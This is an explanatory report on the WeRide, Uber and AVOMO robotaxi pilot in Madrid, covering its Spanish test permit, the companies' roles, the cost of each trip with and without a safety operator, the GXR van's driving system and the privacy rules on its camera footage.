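# The WeRide and Uber robotaxi pilot in Madrid

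## What was announced in Madrid and what has happened since

The WeRide and Uber robotaxi pilot in Madrid is a project to carry paying passengers in self-driving cars. WeRide, a Chinese company, supplies the driving technology. Uber supplies the ride-hailing app and the customers, and AVOMO, the autonomous-driving division of Moove Cars Group, runs the fleet. The three companies announced the project on 2 June 2026 as Spain's first commercial robotaxi pilot, and they aim to start paid rides by the end of the year.

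As far as public reports show, the service had not opened by early December 2026. The companies hold a testing permit that Spain's national traffic authority, the Dirección General de Tráfico (DGT), granted in September. They have about twenty vans on the road, each with a driver on board. Nobody has reported the vans carrying passengers, whether paying or not.

Part of that answer is inferred from a lack of reports of rides in Madrid. The best evidence is WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its statement of third-quarter results, dated 20 November. In it, WeRide told investors that the Spanish permit authorises tests of its GXR vehicle and that mapping of the Madrid area had begun ahead of a launch, but it mentioned no rides there. The statement highlights accelerating business in Europe, so WeRide would very likely have mentioned paying customers in Spain if it had any. *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%*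 (2026), an article about the same results published four days later by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists Abu Dhabi, Dubai, the canton of Zurich and Singapore as the places abroad where WeRide offers robotaxi services. The list may not be complete, and a service could have started since, but the companies publicised the permit, so it would be odd for them to start a service without announcing it.

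### Robotaxis, Level 4 and the person on board

A robotaxi is a car for hire driven by an automated system, the hardware and software that steer, brake, accelerate and respond to traffic. The word covers cars with and without a human supervisor on board, so readers can't tell from a headline about robotaxis in Madrid whether the cars have one.

Nearly every announcement about the project uses the term "Level 4", which comes from a scale of 0 to 5 published by the engineering association SAE International. At Level 2, common in new cars, the system steers and keeps its distance from other cars while the human watches the road the whole time. At Level 3, the human may look away but has to take over when the system prompts them. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within defined places and conditions, and if something goes wrong, it brings the car to safety without needing a human to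 take over. Level 5 would do the same with no limits on where or when.

Engineers call those limits the operational design domain, or ODD, and this report calls them the operating domain. They define the roads, hours, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. One Level 4 car might handle a few quiet streets on dry afternoons, and another a whole city at night in the rain. Both would carry the same label because "Level 4" describes how the system and the human share the work, so it doesn't measure how much of Madrid the car can handle.

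A safety operator is a trained person who supervises the car and can take control. The companies write "vehicle specialist" or "vehicle operator", and Spanish newspapers tend to write *conductor* (driver). A car is driverless only when it runs without such a person in it. A Level 4 car can still have a safety operator, because the level describes what the makers designed the system to do, and the operator stays until both the companies and the authorities are willing to rely on the design alone.

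### From the first mention to the present

Uber named Madrid as a robotaxi city in February 2026. The project dates from 2 June, when WeRide and Uber presented it as their first joint entry into Europe, according to *WeRide Partners with Uber to Enter Spain, Will Launch Robotaxi Service* (2026), by the Chinese car-industry site Gasgoo.

Under the plan announced in June, passengers would book rides through the Uber app, and each car would at first have a safety operator on board. The fleet would grow to "hundreds" of cars as the project met its milestones, and driverless service would come later.

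None of this was running or had a permit in June, but the trade press was already writing about it in the present tense. *WeRide and Uber bring robotaxis to Madrid* (Leggett, 2026) appeared on 4 June, more than three months before the first test permit.

The permit came on 10 September. Sia (2026) reported in *WeRide, Uber, AVOMO secure Spain's first L4 autonomous passenger vehicle permit* that the DGT issued it under ES-AV, its framework programme for testing automated vehicles. It covers 20 supervised vehicles, and the companies promised commercial rides by the end of 2026 when they announced it, according to Popa (2026) in *WeRide and Uber get Spain's first Level 4 driving permit*.

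Two descriptions of the permit have circulated since that day. WeRide calls it an operating licence, which suggests a fully licensed taxi business. *Uber recebe autorização para testes de condução autónoma em Madrid* (2026), from the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP, describes it more narrowly as a set of licences to test Level 4 cars on Madrid's public roads. The narrower description is safer, and WeRide's own results statement supports it. The company calls the permit an operating licence there, but explains in the next sentence that it authorises tests.

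Driving began within days of the announcement. *Los robotaxis en Madrid, un pulso entre tecnología acelerada y regulación lenta* (Lamor, 2026) reported on 20 September that the partners had put some twenty black vans on the streets a week earlier, with drivers. The vans were working between Alcobendas, a town just north of the capital, and Hortaleza, a district in the city's north-east, in a zone of about 25 square kilometres, compared with about 600 for the municipality of Madrid alone. They were covered in cameras, sensors and radars to gather information on road signs, street layout, the surroundings and the behaviour of other drivers.

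This describes mapping, which fits what WeRide told its investors two months later. It leaves open how much of the steering in Madrid the automated system has done, rather than the person in the driver's seat. It also leaves open where the service will run, since the companies could launch in only part of the mapped area or extend that area.

Lamor also reported a warning from the DGT that getting from these tests to the market will take a long time. The DGT had issued the permit ten days earlier, and its warning is hard to reconcile with a launch in the same calendar year.

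On 22 October, Monika (2026) reported in *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* that WeRide still planned to start in Madrid before the end of the year and was moving from road testing towards deployment. Browning (2026) reported in *Waymo joins Uber and WeRide in Madrid robotaxi race* that Waymo, the robotaxi firm owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had announced on 20 October that it would begin test drives in Madrid and aimed to launch a service there in 2027.

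In local coverage that week, Herrera Nieto's *Robotaxis sin conductor llegan a Madrid, Getafe y Alcobendas* (2026) discussed the Waymo and Uber tests together and described the robotaxis as "sin conductor", without a driver. But Lamor found drivers in the Uber and WeRide vans, and on the day of the permit Economía Digital's *La DGT autoriza a Uber para llevar sus coches autónomos a Madrid* (2026) had already reported that the first tests would have a driver on board. Waymo also planned to begin with specialists behind the wheel. "Sin conductor" is best read as a name for the kind of car. The article also mentions Getafe, a town on the opposite, southern side of the capital, which does not match the zone that Lamor described for WeRide and Uber but may belong to Waymo's tests.

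Little new emerged in November. In *Madrid ensayará los coches autónomos entre dudas sobre accidentes, seguros y responsabilidad*, published by the public broadcaster RTVE on 6 November, Hombrados (2026) was still writing about first tests and unsettled questions of accidents, insurance, civil liability and jobs. When WeRide published its results on 20 November, it gave no launch date for Madrid, although it aimed to cover the whole of central Abu Dhabi and Dubai by the end of the year. The company may have had less to say about Madrid because work there was at an earlier stage, so the omission doesn't prove that it has dropped its Madrid target.

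On 5 December, 26 days of the year remained. The target requires only paid rides, and the plan allows a safety operator on board, so a few fares in a small part of the test zone would meet it. But testing and mapping is the furthest stage anyone has publicly confirmed, and the authority in charge expects the process to take a long time. A launch by 31 December therefore looks doubtful, though it cannot be ruled out.

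### The size of the pilot, and Madrid's place in the queue

The Madrid permit covers twenty vehicles, fewer than one in a hundred of the more than 2,300 robotaxis WeRide had worldwide at the end of October. In Guangzhou, its busiest location in China, each of the company's robotaxis averages 21 rides a day. If all twenty Madrid vans carried passengers and were equally busy, they would provide about 420 rides a day in a region of about seven million people.

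The "hundreds" of cars mentioned in June would mean at least 200, ten times what the permit covers. WeRide can evidently deploy on that scale, since its Middle Eastern fleet grew from about 400 vehicles to about 600 in the three months to the end of October. The supply of cars is therefore unlikely to hold Madrid back. Expansion is more likely to depend on the milestones and on whether local partners are willing to pay for the vehicles.

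Madrid is the fourth of 15 cities that WeRide and Uber plan to enter together. El Español's *Uber prevé operar vehículos autónomos en Madrid a finales de año* (2026) reports this ranking, but its wording could suggest that the alliance has already made headway in all 15.

In June, Gasgoo counted Madrid as the twelfth city in the world for WeRide's robotaxis. That count is higher because it covers all of WeRide's business, including Chinese cities such as Guangzhou, and not only its work with Uber. It was also generous, since WeRide did not yet have a permitted test car in Madrid, let alone a service. Both figures give Madrid's place in a programme of expansion, not the number of cities where the public can order a ride today.

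### Who governs what

Three layers of government have a say over a robotaxi in Madrid, and the announcements tend to blur them.

The DGT, a national body, decides whether automated vehicles may be tested on public roads. Its permit of 10 September is the only authorisation for the project that the companies have made public.

The Comunidad de Madrid, the regional government, covers the capital and surrounding towns, including Alcobendas. It administers the VTC licences for private hire cars with drivers, under which most Uber rides in Madrid run. Sia reported that "the Madrid government" supported the permit. This almost certainly means the regional government, because the Comunidad de Madrid (2026) issued its own statement on the same day, promising in the headline that the region would be the first in Europe with a service of autonomous cars and taxis. This political endorsement is useful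 to the companies, but the region has no power to authorise automated cars for road use. The claim to be first is also hard to reconcile with the robotaxi service that 凤凰网 listed in the canton of Zurich.

The city council, the Ayuntamiento de Madrid, manages traffic and parking on the city's own streets and licenses its taxis. It has had no visible part in the project so far. That could change once the cars begin stopping at kerbs to pick up and drop off passengers, which concerns the council more directly than driving through. A second council is also involved, because the vans have been operating between Hortaleza, which is part of the city, and Alcobendas, a separate municipality with its own mayor and traffic rules.

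## How the three companies divide the work and the money

WeRide, Uber and AVOMO announced in June who would do what in Madrid, but they have not published their contracts, so it is not public who bought the twenty vans, how the three will divide a fare, or who covers the loss if the vans stand empty. The best guide is WeRide's account to investors of its business outside China, where local partners pay for the cars and WeRide charges them for the driving. If Madrid follows that pattern, most of the risk falls on AVOMO, or on whoever finances its fleet, unless Uber has agreed to share it.

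A service with a safety operator in every car will almost certainly lose money. On the assumptions below, each trip would cost about €23 even if the Madrid cars were as busy as WeRide's cars in China. With one remote assistant for every 40 cars, the cost would fall to about €10.

### What each company brings

WeRide provides the automated driving system and the GXR, the van fitted with it. In its third-quarter statement, WeRide describes its work abroad as driving technology and remote support, in which staff elsewhere help a car when its software cannot determine how to proceed.

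Uber brings customers to the pilot. People in Madrid already order cars with drivers through its app, so robotaxis can take some of those requests instead of having to attract their own riders. Uber has no driving technology of its own. It sold its self-driving division in 2020, according to TNW's *WeRide and Uber take their robotaxi partnership to Madrid*, and now relies on partners such as Wayve and Nissan in Tokyo and WeRide in Madrid. Uber normally keeps part of each fare, but its share in Madrid is not public.

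AVOMO handles the fleet's day-to-day operations, according to TechNode's *WeRide and Uber to launch Spain's first robotaxi service* (2026). This work covers parking, charging, cleaning, repairs and staffing. AVOMO already does this for Uber in Austin and Atlanta, where TNW's *Spain gives WeRide and Uber its first permit for Level 4* reports that its business covers around 400 vehicles and more than 200 specialists.

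One specialist for every two cars is far too few to put a supervisor in each car, so most of these specialists presumably service cars that run without one. AVOMO's American experience is therefore most relevant to a later stage in Madrid, when the cars run driverless. The first phase needs people to sit in the cars all day. AVOMO's owner, Moove Cars Group, knows how to staff cars well because it runs private-hire (VTC) cars in Madrid. That business also gives the group a stake in carrying Uber's passengers both with human drivers and by robotaxi.

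In the United States, AVOMO looks after the robotaxis that Uber launched in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. These cars use Waymo's technology, and Waymo now plans its own service in Madrid, where it would compete with AVOMO's partners, WeRide and Uber.

TNW also reports that "Moove", which it names as AVOMO's parent, raised $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.1 billion. TNW seems to have confused the names. The description better fits a separate company called Moove, which started by financing cars for ride-hailing drivers in Nigeria and also runs robotaxi fleets. The report is not firm enough evidence to count that money as backing for the Madrid project.

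### The agreement between WeRide and Uber

The Madrid pilot is part of a wider agreement. In May 2025, WeRide and Uber said they would bring robotaxis to 15 more cities over five years, and Uber committed another $100 million to WeRide shares. Uber therefore stands to benefit from WeRide's success through both its income from rides and the value of its shares.

Madrid was the fourth joint project, after Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh, and 11 more cities were to follow by 2030. By August, Greater Zurich had become the fifth, according to WeRide's *Accelerating European Expansion Through Proven Asset-Light Model* (2026).

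TNW reports that the two companies plan to put tens of thousands of vehicles on the road under this agreement. WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, used the same phrase on a results call in March, but he was describing the company's worldwide ambition by 2030, with all its partners (WeRide, 2026). The two targets may well refer to largely the same cars.

Either version would require very fast growth, since WeRide had just over 2,300 robotaxis in October. Even 20,000 cars would average more than 1,300 in each of 15 cities, while the Madrid plan mentions only "hundreds". Quartr's *WeRide (WRD) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives a nearer goal of 1,200 vehicles in the Middle East by 2027. WeRide already had about half that number there in October, so this goal is within reach. The larger goal depends on somebody in each new city being willing to pay for the cars.

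### Who pays for the cars

WeRide calls its approach abroad "asset-light", meaning that it doesn't own the cars. It told investors in March that it provides the driving "brain" while its partners own and operate the vehicles, and in November that local partners abroad pay for the fleet. WeRide therefore avoids the cost of buying each robotaxi before the car earns any fares, and the later costs of repairs, insurance and depreciation.

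EqualOcean's *WeRide (文远知行) Partners with Uber to Launch Robotaxi Service in Madrid* presents Madrid as an example of this approach. AVOMO therefore probably owns the vans, though Uber or a leasing company could own them instead. WeRide may also have supplied the first twenty on special terms, because it is currently using them to test its system.

WeRide has given two different accounts of how it earns money from such fleets. In March it told investors that its robotaxi income came from vehicle sales, service fees and a share of ride revenue. Five months later, according to Deep News' *WeRide Sells Its 'Virtual Driver' Service Globally Through a New Licensing Model*, it said that its overseas partners pay a recurring technology fee and a charge for distance driven, and that it takes no cut of the fares. WeRide may take a share of fares mainly in China, or it may have changed its terms between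 the two calls.

The way WeRide is paid affects who loses money when a car stands idle. Suppose a Madrid van spends a week in the depot because few people want a ride. Its owner still bears the depreciation and insurance, and would also owe any fixed technology fee. If WeRide instead charged by distance or took a share of fares, it would lose income along with the owner. Uber would have no car to pay for, so it would lose only its share of the fares, unless it had promised the owner a minimum income. The balance between fixed and variable payments in Madrid is not public.

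WeRide expects the technology fees to exceed $50,000 a year for each car in a well-used driverless fleet. Twenty such cars would bring in about $1 million a year, while the company's total revenue was $48 million in the third quarter alone. For now, Madrid matters to WeRide more as a way into Europe than as a source of income.

The fees are probably not yet WeRide's main source of robotaxi revenue abroad either. That revenue was more than 90 million yuan (about $13 million) in the third quarter. WeRide's Middle Eastern fleet averaged perhaps 500 cars that quarter, which at $50,000 a year each would have produced about $6 million in fees. Vehicle sales probably account for much of the difference. If so, WeRide's income still depends heavily on partners ordering more cars, as well as on passengers riding in the ones they have.

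WeRide has good reason to let others buy the robotaxis. It lost between 1.3 billion and 2.5 billion yuan every year from 2022 to 2025, according to Bamboo Works' *Losses, losses, and more losses*. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost 310 million yuan. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus direct costs, was 138 million yuan, and it spent 465 million on research and development.

WeRide held 4.66 billion yuan (about $696 million) in cash and similar reserves at the end of September. 凤凰网 calculated that this was about 2.47 billion yuan less than nine months earlier, even though the company had increased its short-term bank loans. At that pace the money would last about 17 months. WeRide's finance chief, Jennifer Li, says it will last more than four years, so she must expect the outflow to slow sharply. That is possible, since some of the spending may not recur. In March, for example, the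 board authorised share purchases of up to $100 million. But WeRide can hardly afford to buy hundreds of cars for Madrid itself.

### What one trip costs

A simple formula shows why the safety operator matters so much to whoever pays for the service:

cost per paid trip = (daily cost of the car + daily staff cost per car) ÷ paid trips per day

The companies have not published these costs for Madrid. The example below combines figures that WeRide has given for other places with round assumptions about Spanish costs:

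- **Vehicle:** €60,000, spread over five years, or €33 a day. This is an assumption, not a quoted price for the GXR.
- **Technology fee:** $50,000 a year, the level WeRide expects from driverless fleets. At an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro, that is €119 a day.
- **Charging, insurance, cleaning and repairs:** €50 a day, also assumed.
- **Staff:** €17 an hour, assuming that an employee costs €30,000 a year, including social contributions, and works 1,750 hours. For comparison, Spain's minimum wage in 2025 was €16,576 a year before the employer's contributions.
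- **Hours:** 16 a day, every day of the year, again an assumption.
- **Remote assistance:** one person for 40 cars, the ratio WeRide reported in China in March.
- **Trips:** 21 a day for each car, WeRide's recent average in China, or an assumed 10 a day for a new service in a small area.

| | Safety operator in every car | One remote assistant for 40 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car, technology fee and upkeep, per day | €202 | €202 |
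| Staff, per car per day | €272 | €7 |
| Total, per car per day | €474 | €209 |
| Cost per trip at 10 trips a day | €47 | €21 |
| Cost per trip at 21 trips a day | €23 | €10 |

If an average passenger pays €12 and Uber keeps a quarter, both of which are assumptions, €9 is left to cover the cost of the ride. A car with a safety operator would then need about 53 paid trips a day to cover its costs, or about 40 if Uber took no share. The most trips WeRide reports for any one of its cars in China on a single day in the third quarter is 33.

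The result holds even if some of the guesses behind it are wrong. If WeRide waived its technology fee during the supervised phase, a car would still need about 39 trips a day at €9 each. If instead the staff earned only the minimum wage, the car would need about 45. Much higher fares could close the gap, but passengers can order an ordinary Uber in the same app, so few would pay double for long.

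A supervised robotaxi needs both a human safety operator, at €272 a day, and an automated driving system, at €119 a day. An ordinary private-hire car needs only a human driver. Until the safety operator leaves, the automated system adds to the cost of the ride without saving the cost of a driver.

### What would have to change

Most of the saving comes from taking the person out of the car, which cuts the staff cost from €272 a day to €7. The exact number of cars per assistant matters much less. With one assistant for ten cars, WeRide's ratio in 2024, the cost per trip would rise by only about €1 at 21 trips a day.

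In its results for 2025, WeRide linked breaking even in Abu Dhabi to a permit that let it remove the safety officer from its cars there. It also reported that its robotaxis in Guangzhou had become profitable per vehicle in the third quarter of 2026. Both claims concern the income and cost of running each car, so the company as a whole could still be making large losses. They are also hard to check because, as 凤凰网 pointed out, WeRide gave no figures for profit per car. Wages, fares and traffic in both cities also differ from Madrid's, so breaking even there does not guarantee the same result in Spain.

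Going driverless might not be enough by itself. At €9 a trip, the driverless car in the example would need about 23 trips a day, slightly more than WeRide's average in China. It would also need people to clean it, charge it and fetch it when it breaks down. If AVOMO employed one specialist for every two cars, as it does in the United States, this would add about €41 a day per car at the assumed Spanish wage. The car would then need about 28 trips a day. A service confined to a small part of the region would struggle to reach that number, because many of the trips people want to make would start or end outside that area.

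Cheaper vehicles would help only a little. WeRide told investors in March that it had cut the cost of the GXR's parts by 15%. The same percentage cut to the assumed €60,000 vehicle price would save less than 25 cents a trip at 21 trips a day. The technology fee is a much bigger cost. Once the safety operator is gone, it makes up more than half the daily cost in the example, so what WeRide charges could determine whether AVOMO and Uber make money.

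The companies can afford to lose money on a small pilot, whichever partner covers the loss. At 10 trips a day and €9 a trip, twenty supervised cars would lose about €2.8 million a year, which is small compared with WeRide's quarterly losses. Two hundred would lose about €28 million, so expanding to hundreds of cars would make little sense while each still needs someone on board.

The June plan is consistent with this because driverless service is among the milestones for expanding the fleet, according to Self Driving Cars 360's *WeRide, Uber & Avomo plan robotaxis for Madrid*. Xinhua's *China's WeRide to launch commercial robotaxi pilot service in Madrid* (2026) linked the use of safety operators in the first phase to Spanish regulation, so when the service could start to make money depends partly on the authorities.

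When an analyst asked Tony Han about competitors in March, he said a serious robotaxi company should have at least 50 driverless cars running in a city of a million people or more. Anyone with ten cars and a safety driver behind the wheel, he said, "cannot claim yourself as a robotaxi company". WeRide meets Han's standard in other cities, but not yet in Madrid.

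## How the vehicle drives and how it is prepared for Madrid's streets

WeRide already runs its GXR van without a safety operator in parts of Guangzhou and Beijing, so the pilot's uncertainty lies more in Madrid's streets than in the vehicle. The companies have not reported how often the safety operator has to intervene in Madrid or where they store the video that the vans record.

Almost all the public technical detail comes from WeRide. Its parts lists are probably accurate, because regulators and customers can check them. Its claim that the van "easily handles" merging traffic at rush hour deserves less weight, because WeRide gives no figures to support it.

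### The van and its equipment

WeRide bases the GXR on the Farizon SuperVan, an electric van about five metres long from a commercial-vehicle brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. The van steers by wire, meaning electrical signals carry the steering commands to the wheels, so a computer can steer it by sending the same signals as the steering wheel.

Up to five passengers sit in two rows behind the driver's seat. WeRide launched the model without a front passenger seat to make more room (WeRide, 2024). In Beijing, that space now holds luggage and only the operator may use the driver's seat, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Expands Its Unmanned Driving Fleet! Up to Five Passengers Per Ride*. If the Madrid vans have the same layout, the safety operator won't take up a passenger seat.

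The van has more than 20 sensors. Cameras pick up colour and text, so the software needs them for traffic lights and signs. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, which gives the shape and position of objects even in the dark. A positioning unit combines satellite signals with measurements of the van's own movement. The Madrid vans probably also have radar, which uses radio waves and works better in rain and fog. Lamor reported radars on them, although WeRide's launch announcement mentions the other three kinds of sensor but not radar.

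The sensors on the 2024 model detect objects up to 200 metres ahead. The van covers that distance in about 14 seconds at 50 km/h and in six seconds at 120 km/h, the top speed WeRide gives for the GXR.

The Madrid vans may be the upgraded GXR that the lidar maker RoboSense (2026) announced in March, which was due to start leaving the production line between July and September. Its main lidar has a range of up to 600 metres, and a second type covers blind spots close to the van, according to EVMagz. *Spain grants first national Level 4 autonomous passenger vehicle permit* (Awan, 2026) reported that the twenty Madrid vehicles would have WeRide's "latest" driving technology, which could mean the upgraded model. But the vans were on the street by mid-September, which left little time to build, ship and prepare new ones.

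WeRide developed the van's onboard computer, HPC 3.0, with Lenovo (WeRide, 2025). Its two Nvidia Thor chips together perform up to 2,000 trillion operations a second, which indicates how much software the van can run but not how well it drives. WeRide says the design meets ASIL-D, the strictest level in the car industry's standard for electronic failures, but a computer that meets this standard can still run software that misjudges a roundabout.

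### One moment of driving

A GXR might be travelling at 30 km/h along a street in Hortaleza with one lane in each direction when it encounters a delivery van double-parked 40 metres ahead, a car coming the other way and a motorcycle approaching from behind. It would respond using the five parts of the driving system listed in WeRide's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to the US securities regulator: perception, localization, prediction, planning and control.

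1. **Sensing:** The lidar measures a solid shape in the lane, and the cameras pick up its hazard lights. The software combines the readings into a list of objects with a position, size and speed for each.
2. **Locating:** The software matches the sensor readings against a stored map to work out exactly where the GXR is in its lane. The map also shows where the lane runs, what the centre line looks like and where the next crossing is.
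3. **Predicting:** For each road user, the software estimates several possible movements and how likely each one is. The delivery van will probably stay where it is. The motorcycle may overtake just as the GXR pulls out, and the delivery driver may step into the road.
4. **Choosing a path:** The software compares the options, such as waiting behind the delivery van or passing it after the oncoming car has gone. Spanish traffic rules let drivers go round a stationary vehicle even where they may not overtake, provided the way is clear.
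5. **Controlling:** The computer turns the chosen path into commands for the steering, brakes and motor, and corrects them as the van moves.

The system repeats this cycle many times a second, so it can abandon the manoeuvre if the motorcycle speeds up.

If passing the delivery van takes five seconds at 20 km/h, the GXR covers about 28 metres in that time, and an oncoming car at 30 km/h covers about 42. The GXR therefore needs about 70 metres of clear road, plus a margin. Its sensors reach much further than that, but the van blocks part of their view. A human driver would edge out to look, and the software has to do something similar without frightening the oncoming driver.

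The five parts need not be five separate programs. WeRide says it combines an "end-to-end" model, a neural network that learns to turn sensor data into driving, with a layer of fixed rules. The network can cope with situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but engineers often cannot tell why it chose a particular path. Fixed rules are easier to check, but too rigid for a street where many drivers bend traffic rules. In the Hortaleza example, the network might choose a gap that the rules reject as too short. WeRide has not published how it divides the work between them.

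### Stopping when something fails

The GXR has backups for its steering, brakes and computing, so that if a part breaks, another can take over for long enough to stop the van. WeRide counts eight such systems, and its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) defines a backup as a completely independent module that can take over immediately. If the main steering motor failed in Hortaleza, the second one would keep the van under control while the software slowed it down, looked for a place to stop and pulled over.

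Stopping is not always safe. A van that stops in a narrow street can block an ambulance, and one that stops in a motorway lane can cause a crash, so the software has to choose where to stop as well as when.

Backups also don't help when both computers make the same mistake. If the software mistakes a cyclist for part of a parked car, every component is still working, so nothing triggers the backup, and a second computer running the same software would probably make the same error. In Madrid's first phase, protection against this kind of failure depends on the safety operator noticing it in time. Passengers have a button on the centre console that brings the van to a gradual stop, and a hammer for breaking a window.

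### What remote staff can and cannot do

The van might need a remote assistant when a police officer is waving traffic through a red light, or when a removal lorry is blocking the whole street. In most robotaxi services, the assistant looks at live video and confirms a route, suggests another or tells the car to wait, while the car still does the steering and braking. WeRide has not published the exact commands its staff can give. Its annual report also mentions "remote driving" in emergencies, so staff can evidently control the vehicle more directly in those cases.

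Remote assistants cannot prevent a sudden collision. At 30 km/h the van travels more than eight metres a second. If the video arrived half a second late and the assistant took one second to react, the van would have gone 12.5 metres before the brakes came on. Only the system in the van or the safety operator could brake for a child who stepped out ten metres ahead. The van must also be able to stop by itself if it loses its mobile connection.

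In China, WeRide has one remote assistant for every 40 cars, which works only if the cars seldom need help. If each car needed one minute of help every hour, the assistant would spend 40 minutes of each hour on calls, and about two in three cars that called would have to wait. If each car called once every four hours, only about one in six would have to wait. WeRide attributes its improved ratio to better remote-assistance software and to simulation, which helped it train the system on rare situations. The cars will meet unfamiliar situations in Madrid at first, so each assistant there would probably have to start with fewer cars.

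The companies have not disclosed where Madrid's remote staff would work. The location affects wages, and it also affects privacy because the staff need live video of the street.

### From request to drop-off

A ride in Madrid would probably work much like one in WeRide's services elsewhere. The passenger would enter a destination in the Uber app. In Abu Dhabi, people can get a robotaxi by ordering UberX or Uber Comfort, or by choosing the "Autonomous" category. The app has to check that the whole trip lies within the operating domain, and would offer a car with a driver if it doesn't.

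Passengers may have to walk to their pick-up point. In Guangzhou and Beijing, they used to choose from a fixed list of hundreds of places. WeRide now suggests three points near the passenger instead and plans to extend this to more cities. In Madrid, each point would need a stretch of kerb where a five-metre van can stop legally and people can get out without stepping into traffic.

Passengers would board through doors that open 1.83 metres wide, with the safety operator already in the driver's seat. At the destination, a delivery lorry might be blocking the planned drop-off space. The van would then have to stop somewhere else nearby or go round the block, and the passengers would have a slightly longer walk.

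### Preparing a new city

WeRide does not publish a standard timetable for launching in a city, so the stages below combine the activities Awan lists under the Madrid permit with the usual order of WeRide's launches elsewhere. These are engineering stages and may not match the DGT's legal test phases.

| Stage | What happens | Madrid in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mapping | People drive while the sensors record the streets | Began in September |
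| Route validation | Engineers check the map, the planned routes and the stopping places | The permit allows it; no published results |
| Supervised automated driving | The system drives and the safety operator corrects it | The permit allows supervised tests; their extent is not public |
| Rides with passengers | Staff or invited guests ride first, then the public | No reported rides |
| Driverless running | The safety operator leaves the car | The permit covers supervised vehicles only |

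Recording the streets should be quick. If the 25-square-kilometre zone has 500 kilometres of street and the vans drive each one ten times in each direction, the total is 10,000 kilometres. Twenty vans could cover that in five days at 100 kilometres a day each. It takes longer to find the places where the system drives badly, change the software or the map, and check that the change hasn't caused a new problem elsewhere.

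Part of that work happens in simulation. WeRide's GENESIS program builds a virtual city where engineers can replay a difficult scene with changes. They could, for example, move the double-parked van in Hortaleza a metre to the left, or add rain and a second motorcycle. WeRide says this compresses millions of kilometres of road testing into days. The results depend on how realistic the simulated drivers are, which is one reason to collect data on how people in Madrid behave.

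WeRide's other launches have taken very different amounts of time. In Dubai, it opened rides to the public in December 2025 and was charging for driverless rides by March 2026. In Singapore, the project had completed more than 1,000 trial rides and 30,000 kilometres by about the time it opened to the public in spring 2026. In the Huangpu district of Guangzhou, the GXR completed 11 months of road testing and obtained its certification and licence before starting a driverless round-the-clock service, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. WeRide had already been running public robotaxis for about five years when that testing began.

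The twenty Madrid vans could match Singapore's 30,000 kilometres in about 15 days, so distance alone would not prevent supervised rides by the end of December. The companies have published nothing that would help an outsider judge whether the vans drive well enough. Removing the safety operator will almost certainly take longer. The closest precedent is in Zurich, where WeRide runs what it calls the first robobus service in Europe with no safety operator on board, but a taxi, unlike a small bus, has to pick people up all over a district.

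### The zone between Alcobendas and Hortaleza

The zone covers 25 square kilometres, the area of a square with five-kilometre sides, so few trips within it could be longer than about seven kilometres in a straight line. The companies have not published its boundaries. Awan reported that the vans would work in various busy areas of Greater Madrid, which suggests this is the first of several zones.

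The district of Hortaleza includes newer neighbourhoods, such as Sanchinarro and Valdebebas, with wide avenues and many roundabouts, as well as older streets with less room. Fast roads such as the M-40 and the A-1 run through this part of Madrid, and a service that avoided them would have to take some passengers on longer routes.

Lamor describes in broad terms what the vans are recording, so the table separates what he names from what can only be inferred from how Madrid's traffic works.

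| Local feature | Why it needs work | Who mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Signs and signals | Some signs carry conditions in Spanish; a flashing amber light can let drivers turn while pedestrians are crossing on green | Lamor names signs |
| Roundabouts | Drivers should leave from the outside lane, but many cut across from an inner one | Lamor names road design, not roundabouts |
| Double parking | The van has to tell a parked vehicle from a queue, then use the oncoming lane | Inferred; Lamor names only other drivers' behaviour |
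| Motorcycles | Riders pass between lanes of slow traffic and gather at the front at red lights | Inferred |
| Roadworks | Temporary yellow markings replace the white ones on the map | WeRide names construction zones for the GXR in general, not for Madrid |

Signs are probably the easiest of these, because their number is limited, they stay in one place and engineers can add them to the map. WeRide also dealt with Spanish signs when it ran one of its robobuses in central Barcelona in 2025, although that vehicle's top speed is only 40 km/h.

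Roundabouts and motorcycles are harder because the right action depends on what another person does next. At a busy roundabout, a van that waits for a perfect gap may not move for minutes, and the drivers behind it may start to take risks, but pushing in like a local leaves less room for error. WeRide can adjust how assertively the van drives, but it cannot simply copy the setting from Guangzhou or Abu Dhabi, where drivers have different habits. According to Awan, the Madrid permit is the first national approval for the GXR in the EU, so WeRide has little experience with this vehicle on comparable streets.

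### What the cameras record

A robotaxi films the people it passes. WeRide says in its annual report that its vehicles record video inside and outside the cabin, their location, the commands they receive, warnings, and how humans drive them. In Madrid, the data on human driving would cover the safety operators, so their employer would have a detailed record of their work.

WeRide says that software automatically masks faces and number plates before video leaves the vehicle, and that the company then deletes the original clips. The exception is emergencies, such as remote driving, when staff may need to see the street live and unmasked. WeRide says it doesn't keep that footage once the emergency is over. It promises to keep other data only as long as necessary, but doesn't give a number of days.

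The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in Madrid wherever the supplier is based. It covers any information about an identifiable person, such as a face, a number plate or a passenger's route. Masking helps a great deal, but the law applies as soon as the camera captures a face, before the software hides it. The companies need a legal basis for filming, must tell people about it and may not collect more data than they need. Filming public streets on this scale would also normally require a written privacy risk assessment beforehand.

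WeRide says it asks for consent, which passengers can give by accepting terms in an app, but a pedestrian in Hortaleza has no such option. For passers-by, the companies would probably rely on "legitimate interest", which allows a company to process personal data without consent if its need outweighs the effect on the people concerned. They have not published their reasoning or said which of the three is legally responsible for the video.

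Data storage is the biggest gap. WeRide's annual report lists a data centre in Guangzhou for data from China and one in California for data from the United States. It lists none in the EU, although WeRide already had vehicles in France and Belgium. The report covers 2025, before the Madrid project began, so the companies may have arranged European storage since.

WeRide also says that it does not transfer personal or mapping data between countries. If that holds for Madrid, engineers in Guangzhou cannot download Spanish video to improve the system. If they viewed it remotely on a European server, EU regulators could still treat that as a transfer. In 2025 Ireland's data-protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mainly over access to European users' data by staff in China. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as equivalent to its own, so the companies would need extra legal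 safeguards for any transfer and would have to show that they work.

### A Chinese supplier on European roads

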